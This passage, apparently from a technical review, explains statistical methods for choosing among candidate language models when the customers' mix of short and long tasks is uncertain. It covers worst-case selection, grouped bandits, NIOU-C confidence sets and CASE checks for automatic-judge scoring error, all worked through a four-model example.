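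The exponential error bound covers only the plain version. When the means are unknown, nobody has determined which shares of the runs make the error decay fastest, or how to reach that rate. A procedure whose shares converge to fixed targets on the worst scenarios would have to identify those scenarios, which takes runs that additive allocation doesn't need. Convergence to the right shares wouldn't guarantee the best decay rate either. Even with a single distribution, where the problem is ordinary selection, Goldberger's theorem shows that no procedure can match the static oracle on every set of three or more candidates.

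### Reusing runs across task mixes

All these procedures treat a run on B at 20% long tasks as uninformative about B at 60%. This is reasonable for a simulation in which each distribution produces different service times, but it discards information when a language model is tested on short and long tasks. A short task is the same in every mix, so its score counts towards B's accuracy on all three mixes, with a different weight for each.

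The company therefore needs to estimate only eight accuracies, one for each of the four candidates on each of the two task types. These determine all 12 scenarios, and would determine 1,200 if the company considered a much finer list of mixes. Wan and colleagues and Li and colleagues leave sets with infinitely many distributions to future research. But if the set consists of mixtures of recorded types, the number of distributions doesn't matter, because each candidate's worst mix is at an end or corner of the set.

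Reusing runs makes it much easier to identify B's worst mix. When each scenario is sampled separately, the additive formula gives B 1,144 runs at 40% and 1,453 at 60%, and B scores lower at 40% about 4% of the time. If the company pools all of B's runs by type, B looks worse at 40% only if it scores higher on long tasks than on short ones in those runs. This practically never happens, because the true difference is 15 points in favour of short tasks and the standard error of the estimated difference is 1.6 points. Pooling also reduces the variance of B's estimated accuracy at 60% by nearly half.

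The company can do even better by planning for reuse from the start. It no longer has to use runs to find B's worst mix, so it can treat the problem as ordinary selection at 60% long tasks and use Neyman allocation within each candidate.

| Candidate | Runs | Share on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,520 | 68% |
| B | 1,600 | 64% |
| C | 745 | 64% |
| D | 135 | 61% |

The chance of a wrong choice is then at most about 0.7%. When the company samples scenarios separately, the chance can reach 2.1% even with the best division in the earlier table. D has so few runs that it may appear to do worse on short tasks than on long ones. Its worst-case score would then be even lower than its score at 60%, so the mistake does no harm.

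Reuse also introduces correlations that the formulas don't account for. Li and colleagues found that, in additive allocation, PCS rose when different candidates faced the same random conditions under each distribution, as it does when language models attempt the same items. PCS fell when the scenarios of a single candidate shared conditions, because a weak candidate with lucky scores then looked good in all its scenarios at once. In their tests, a shared run counted against the budget once for each scenario, so sharing saved no runs. In a language model test, one run provides data for every mix, and in the example the gain in precision outweighs the harm from correlation.

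In some ambiguity sets, runs from one setting can't be reused for another. For example, the company may be unsure whether its customers will let the model search the web, and runs with a search tool don't determine the model's accuracy without one. Each setting then needs its own runs. Under additive allocation, the company tests the leader in every setting and each other candidate mainly in the setting where it looks weakest.

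### Grouped bandits

*Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) studies a closely related problem, which is to find the group of arms whose worst arm is best. If each group is a candidate and each arm is a scenario, this is the worst-case selection problem. If the company allows any share of long tasks from 0% to 100%, the arms can also be the eight cells, because each candidate's worst mix then contains only one type of task.

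An arm may belong to several groups, as when two routers send the same type of task to the same model.

Wang and Scarlett warn against finding each group's worst arm separately and then comparing the results. In their example, every arm in one group has a mean of at least 0.8, and every arm in the other has a mean of at most 0.1. The two worst arms in the second group have means of 0.01 and 0.00999, so telling them apart would take an enormous number of runs. A few runs on each arm are enough to show which group is better.

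They give two algorithms. Successive elimination keeps a confidence interval for each arm. It stops testing an arm that can no longer be the worst in any surviving group, and drops a group when its worst arm is clearly below another group's. The other algorithm adapts StableOpt, a method from robust optimization. It finds the lowest upper confidence limit in each group, picks the group where that limit is highest, and tests the arm in that group with the lowest lower confidence limit. In experiments with 100 arms in ten groups, elimination needed far fewer runs than the separate searches. StableOpt found good groups sooner than elimination.

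Their main guarantees are for fixed confidence. The upper and lower limits on the number of runs are close when groups are small and each arm belongs to few groups, but can be far apart otherwise. If half the arms in a large group are bad, testing a few at random is enough to reject the group, but successive elimination starts by testing every arm. Li and colleagues' procedure also starts with a run on every scenario. If only one arm in the group is bad, a procedure may have to search the whole group for it, and the lower limit doesn't account for this search.

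*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) assumes a fixed budget but defines the best candidate differently. Each candidate has several attributes, such as its accuracy on each task type. A candidate is feasible if every attribute exceeds a preset threshold, and the aim is to find the feasible candidate with the highest average. For example, a company might require at least 55% accuracy on both task types and otherwise want the highest accuracy on the tested mix. A then qualifies by one point and is the best choice, with 80% accuracy on that mix. If the company raises the threshold to 60%, only B qualifies.

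The worst-case rule would choose B in both cases if any mix were possible. A threshold suits a company that knows the lowest performance it can accept and doesn't want to give up average accuracy for protection beyond that.

Mukherjee and Moharir's algorithm adds two kinds of sampling to Successive Rejects. In their experiments, they divided 56% of the budget equally among the surviving candidates' attributes. They gave 24% to attributes whose averages were close to the threshold relative to the number of runs they had received, to catch candidates that only seemed feasible. The last 20% went to attributes below the threshold, so that a few unlucky scores wouldn't eliminate a feasible candidate.

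After each round, the algorithm drops the candidate with the lowest score. A candidate's score is its average if all its attributes are above the threshold, and its lowest attribute otherwise. With ten candidates and five attributes, the algorithm selected the right candidate more often than three simpler methods when feasibility was in doubt. When every candidate was clearly feasible, a version of Successive Rejects did slightly better because it used no extra runs to check the threshold.

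The paper also proves upper and lower bounds on the error. Their exponents depend in the same way on the budget and the problem's difficulty, but for scores between 0 and 1 the constants in them differ by a factor of several thousand. The difficulty grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so confirming that A's 56% on long tasks is above a threshold of 55% would be about as hard as detecting a one-point gap between two candidates. A company free to choose its threshold could save many runs by setting it at 50% or 60%.

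## Checking whether one candidate wins throughout the set

The worst-case rule always selects one candidate, however wide the ambiguity set is. Song and Nelson warn that this candidate will often perform poorly under the true distribution. In their inventory example, if mean daily demand could be anywhere from 24 to 28 units, the policy with the best worst case restocks to 60 units. At the true mean of 26, restocking to 55 is cheaper.

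The company can also use the set to check whether one candidate is best under every distribution in it. If so, the company can choose that candidate without knowing more about its customers. Otherwise, the company can report every candidate that might still be best.

### Comparing differences

A leads B when less than one third of the tasks are long, and B leads when more are. A therefore wins throughout a set of mixes with 10% to 30% long tasks, and B wins throughout a set from 35% to 60%. In a set from 20% to 40%, some mixes favour A and others favour B.

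Comparing the two models' accuracy ranges gives a weaker result. Between 10% and 30% long tasks, A's accuracy runs from 77% to 83% and B's from 76.5% to 79.5%. The ranges overlap, although A is ahead at every mix in the set, because A's accuracy at 30% long tasks is lower than B's at 10%. But both models would face the same mix in deployment. Similarly, between 20% and 60% long tasks, C's range of 66% to 74% overlaps with those of A and B. Yet B beats C by 3 points on short tasks and 8 on long ones, so C can't be the best at any mix.

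*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet 6 pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Bet 1 has the higher expected payoff at every allowed probability, so comparing the bets in pairs eliminates bet 6. Bet 6 survives if each bet's range of expected payoffs is worked out separately and the ranges are then compared, because its expected payoff could be as high as 2.78 and no other bet guarantees that much.

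The worst-case rule selects bet 5, which pays 2.35 either way, although at every allowed probability some other bet is better. The pairwise check also keeps bet 5, because no single bet beats it at all of those probabilities. It would also keep a model that solved 83% of short tasks and 61% of long ones. At any mix, either A or B would beat that model, but neither would beat it at every mix between 20% and 60%. If the company wants only candidates that could be the best, it must compare each one with all its rivals at the same mix.

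### When winning on every type is not enough

A model that wins on average accuracy for each task type also wins on every mix of them. Some other measures, such as AUROC, lack this property. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), by Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, studies AUROC for scores that flag a model's likely mistakes. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The two answers may come from different tasks, so mixing tasks creates comparisons that no single task contains.

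In one constructed example, a warning score perfectly separates mistakes from correct answers within each of three tasks, but its level depends mostly on the task. Its AUROC is 1 on any single task, 0.75 on an even mix of two and 0.67 on an even mix of all three. A second score with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix is worse on each task and on every mix of two tasks, but better on the even mix of all three.

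Movahhedrad and colleagues also compared 35 warning scores on 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave to four sets of questions. In the held-out half of the data, one score beat the other on all four sets in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs the order reversed for some mix of the sets. Converting each score to ranks within each set removed all 66 reversals.

The audit has three possible results: a proof that the order holds throughout the set, a mix that reverses it, or "unresolved" when the evidence is insufficient. It requires users to justify the set with outside information, because choosing a convenient range after seeing the scores changes the claim.

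### A confidence set built from customer data

*Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) presents NIOU-C, a procedure that builds the ambiguity set from data and returns every candidate that can't be distinguished from the best. It developed from a 2024 conference paper by Gonzalez and colleagues. The procedure is for users who have one batch of data and can't collect more. General Motors, for example, has used simulation to compare vehicle features based on a one-time consumer survey.

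The ambiguity set consists of different ways to weight the observed data. With n observations, equal weighting gives each one a weight of 1/n. Another set of weights w₁ to wₙ, adding up to 1, belongs to the set if

−2 Σ log(n wⱼ) ≤ c.

The left side is zero for equal weights and rises as the weights become more uneven. This way of measuring how well a distribution fits the data is called empirical likelihood, and it doesn't assume a family such as the normal or exponential. The limit c comes from a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each rival. For four candidates and 95% confidence, c is 7.81. With this limit, if the company has read 50 requests and 20 of them were long, the set covers long-task shares from about 22% to 60%.

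For each ordered pair of candidates, NIOU-C finds the largest lead the first could have over the second within the set. A candidate stays in the confidence set only if its largest lead is positive against every rival. The table gives these leads in percentage points, calculated from the models' true accuracies on each type.

| Candidate | Largest lead over A | Largest lead over B | In the confidence set? |
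|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.6 | Yes |
| B | 3.9 | – | Yes |
| C | −2.0 | −4.1 | No |
| D | −12.1 | −16.0 | No |

The leads also limit the loss from a wrong choice. If the true mix is in the set, choosing A loses at most 3.9 points and choosing B at most 1.6. According to Song and Nelson, if the possible losses are small, any remaining candidate will do, and the company can decide on another criterion, such as price. If the possible losses are large, it may be better to wait for more data.

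In a general simulation, the mean result is a complicated function of the input distribution, so NIOU-C needs three steps:

1. Make R₁ runs of each candidate with the observed data, and estimate how its mean would change if each observation had slightly more weight.
2. Use these estimates as a straight-line approximation, and find the weights that give each candidate its largest lead over each rival.
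3. Make R₂ runs of both candidates in each pair under those weights, and average the difference.

This takes kR₁ + 2k(k − 1)R₂ runs. For four candidates, R₁ = 400 and R₂ = 100 would use the whole budget of 4,000. But with 100 runs each, the difference between A and B has a standard error of nearly six points, so the company would learn very little from step 3. It doesn't need these steps, because each model's accuracy is exactly linear in the share of long tasks. It can pool all its runs by task type and calculate every lead from the averages.

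### Assumptions and a smaller set

The guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, that different data sources are independent, and that one candidate is uniquely the best. Each run must use a fixed number of inputs. The results must not have extreme tails, a condition that scores between 0 and 1 always meet. The probability that the set contains the best candidate is at least the stated level in the limit, as the amount of data grows and R₁ and R₂ grow faster still. The theorem gives no guarantee for a finite sample. The weights apply only to observed requests, so the set can't include a type of task missing from the data.

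Another assumption is that the candidates respond to the inputs differently enough for the covariance matrix of their responses to have full rank. The four-model example is an exception, though Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely in practice. It has only two task types, so the share of long tasks determines every model's change in accuracy. The correct chi-squared limit is then 3.84, with one degree of freedom, and using 7.81 makes the set wider than necessary.

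An extension, NIOU-C:E, estimates how strongly the comparisons are correlated and lowers the limit accordingly. In the example they are perfectly correlated, so the limit falls to 3.84 and the set narrows to between 27% and 54% long tasks. Both A and B still remain. With ten candidates and 90% confidence, the original limit is 14.7, while the extension's is at most about 6.4.

Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues tested both versions on ten simulated candidates, with a target of 90%. The table shows how often the set contained the best candidate, and the set's average size. The rows marked "exact" use exact formulas instead of runs, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the input distribution.

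| Observations per source | R₁ and R₂ | NIOU-C contains the best | Average size | NIOU-C:E contains the best | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 and 25 | 97.8% | 5.6 | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 400 and 100 | 99.9% | 7.3 | 92.4% | 3.8 |
| 100 | exact | 100% | 8.5 | 96.8% | 4.4 |
| 1,600 | 6,400 and 1,600 | 100% | 2.7 | 99.3% | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | exact | 100% | 3.0 | 99.9% | 1.8 |

With 100 observations, NIOU-C kept 8.5 of the ten candidates even when the results were exact. That number fell with more observations but rose with more runs. When the estimates in step 1 are noisy, step 2 misses the most favourable weights for each candidate, so it underestimates the leads. A small confidence set can therefore mean there were too few runs. In a harder problem with three candidates, 100 observations and the fewest runs, even NIOU-C contained the best candidate only 81% of the time.

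They also compared nine ways of adding capacity to a queue with three servers. Song and Nelson's procedure requires the user to choose a family of distributions for the service times. Here the chosen family was exponential, but the true distribution had two peaks. The less conservative of the procedure's two versions kept the best plan in 62.7% of repetitions with 100 observations per server but only 44.6% with 400, because the additional data made its estimates more precise without correcting the wrong assumption. NIOU-C kept the best plan more than 99% of the time at both sample sizes, with an average of about two plans in the set. It also did well when service times were exponential, keeping an average of 2.0 plans with 100 observations, compared with 2.7 and 4.9 for the two versions of Song and Nelson's procedure.

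Language model leaderboards can also report groups of candidates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a method that sorts models into tiers with a guaranteed error rate. After half of the MMLU questions, the top 20 models fell into only about three tiers. The tiers account only for sampling error on the benchmark, so a change in the mix of tasks could still reorder the models.

### When the scores themselves may be wrong

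The same kind of check works when the scoring is uncertain. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study a company that assigns one model to each of several workloads, such as coding and customer support, while keeping total serving cost within a budget. This would be a standard optimization problem if the company knew every model's quality on every workload.

In practice, the company estimates quality from its logs, which can mislead in two ways. A cheap model may look good because it received the easier requests, and an automatic judge may score longer answers or one model's style too highly. Running the models on randomly chosen requests removes the first bias but not the second, because the judge still scores answers the same way. If a judge overrates one model by five points on every workload, the data look the same as if the model really were five points better.

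Khosravi and Huo's method, CASE, therefore assumes that the scoring error is limited, so the true quality of each combination of model and workload lies in an interval whose width, η, they call the evaluator band. CASE then tests whether the current assignment is optimal for every table of qualities within these intervals.

Scoring errors can change which assignment is best only if they differ between models. If a judge overrates every model by the same amount on long tasks, the scores of all possible assignments rise equally and the best one stays the same. An error that favors only A can change the best assignment because it raises the scores of only those assignments that use A.

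Suppose 40% of customers' tasks are long, A and B cost 3 cents per task, C and D cost 1 cent, and the company can spend an average of 2.2 cents per task. Using A for short tasks and B for long ones would cost too much. The best affordable assignment uses A for short tasks and C for long ones, with an accuracy of 74.8%. Using C for short tasks and B for long ones gives 73.2%.

CASE tests the first assignment by building an adverse table. It lowers the quality of each selected combination to the bottom of its interval and raises all the others to the top of theirs. The evaluator band is four points wide, so each number moves by two. The selected combinations are in bold.

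| Candidate | Short, estimated | Short, adverse | Long, estimated | Long, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.86** | **0.84** | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.80 | **0.58** | **0.56** |
| D | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

CASE then solves the assignment problem again with the adverse table. The current assignment now scores 72.8% and the alternative 75.2%, so the evidence doesn't settle the choice. It would settle it only if the band were 1.6 points or less.

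These two solutions are enough to cover every table in the set. When two assignments use the same model for a workload, that workload adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't affect the comparison. Where they use different models, the adverse table gives the current assignment's model the lowest value its interval allows and the rival's model the highest. If the current assignment is still the best under this table, no other assignment within the budget can beat it under any table in the set.

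When the test fails, only the combinations on which the two assignments differ can affect that comparison. To choose which scores to collect next, CASE forces each alternative model onto each workload, one at a time, and solves the rest of the problem again. The alternative that lowers total quality least is the closest competitor. CASE then collects scores on random requests from that workload for either the alternative or the current model, if it hasn't already done so. In the example, forcing C onto short tasks or B onto long ones produces the same competing assignment, which is 1.6 points behind. The new scores correct the estimates but don't narrow the evaluator band.

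### Too much scoring error to settle the choice

Khosravi and Huo estimated the evaluator band from KuaiRand, a log from a video platform. They treated content groups as models, clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome that matters. The median band was 12.8 percentage points. On LMArena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, the band for GPT-4o mini as an automatic judge was 33.6 points. Its verdict changed in a third of the comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed.

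They then tested 210 instances of the assignment problem on LLMRouterBench, a collection of model scores for studying request routing. At a band of 12.8 points, the test settled only one. That band came from a different kind of data, with clicks as a crude substitute for likes, so a good grader might give a narrower one. But even a band of two points would have settled only 65 of the 210. The widest band at which the best assignment still won was larger under a tight budget, because a tight budget rules out many expensive alternatives. Its median was 4.6 points when the company could spend 1.25 times the lowest possible amount, and 0.3 points when it could spend eight times that amount.

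Random re-evaluation was still useful. When the scores were accurate and only the assignment of requests biased the logs, CASE recovered 32% of the quality lost by trusting the logs. On KuaiRand, though, perfectly removing the assignment bias gave a worse result than CASE or even the uncorrected log, because the assignment and scoring biases had partly cancelled each other.

CASE's set covers only scoring error. It leaves out the sampling error in the estimated qualities and treats each workload's share as known. A settled result could therefore stop holding if the customers' tasks changed. In the example, if the share of long tasks fell from 40% to 20%, using A for short tasks and C for long ones would cost 2.6 cents per task and exceed the budget. If that share rose above 50%, using C for short tasks and B for long ones would give higher accuracy.

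### More runs or more customer data

Before gathering more evidence, the company should find out whether its uncertainty comes from the runs or from the ambiguity set. It can do this by estimating A's lead over B at both ends of the range of long-task shares.

| Range of long-task shares | A's lead at the lower end | A's lead at the upper end | Runs per model to confirm that A is ahead throughout |
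|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 3.5 points | 2 points | 2,090 |
| 10% to 30% | 3.5 points | 0.5 points | 35,400 |
| 20% to 40% | 2 points | −1 point | No number is enough |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for A to outscore B 95% of the time at the upper end. It assumes separate items for the two models and Neyman allocation between short and long tasks. If A is ahead at both ends but the margin of error includes zero, more runs can settle the comparison. In the last row, A would be ahead at one end and B at the other even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

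The company then needs deployment data to narrow the range, and Wu and Zhou's joint budget can help it decide how much to buy. If 40% of the requests it reads are long, it needs about 200 requests to exclude a share of one third with the chi-squared limit of 3.84, or about 400 with NIOU-C's more cautious limit. At 35%, which is closer to one third, it would need about 3,100 with the chi-squared limit, but B's lead at that share is only a quarter of a point, so choosing A by mistake would make little difference.
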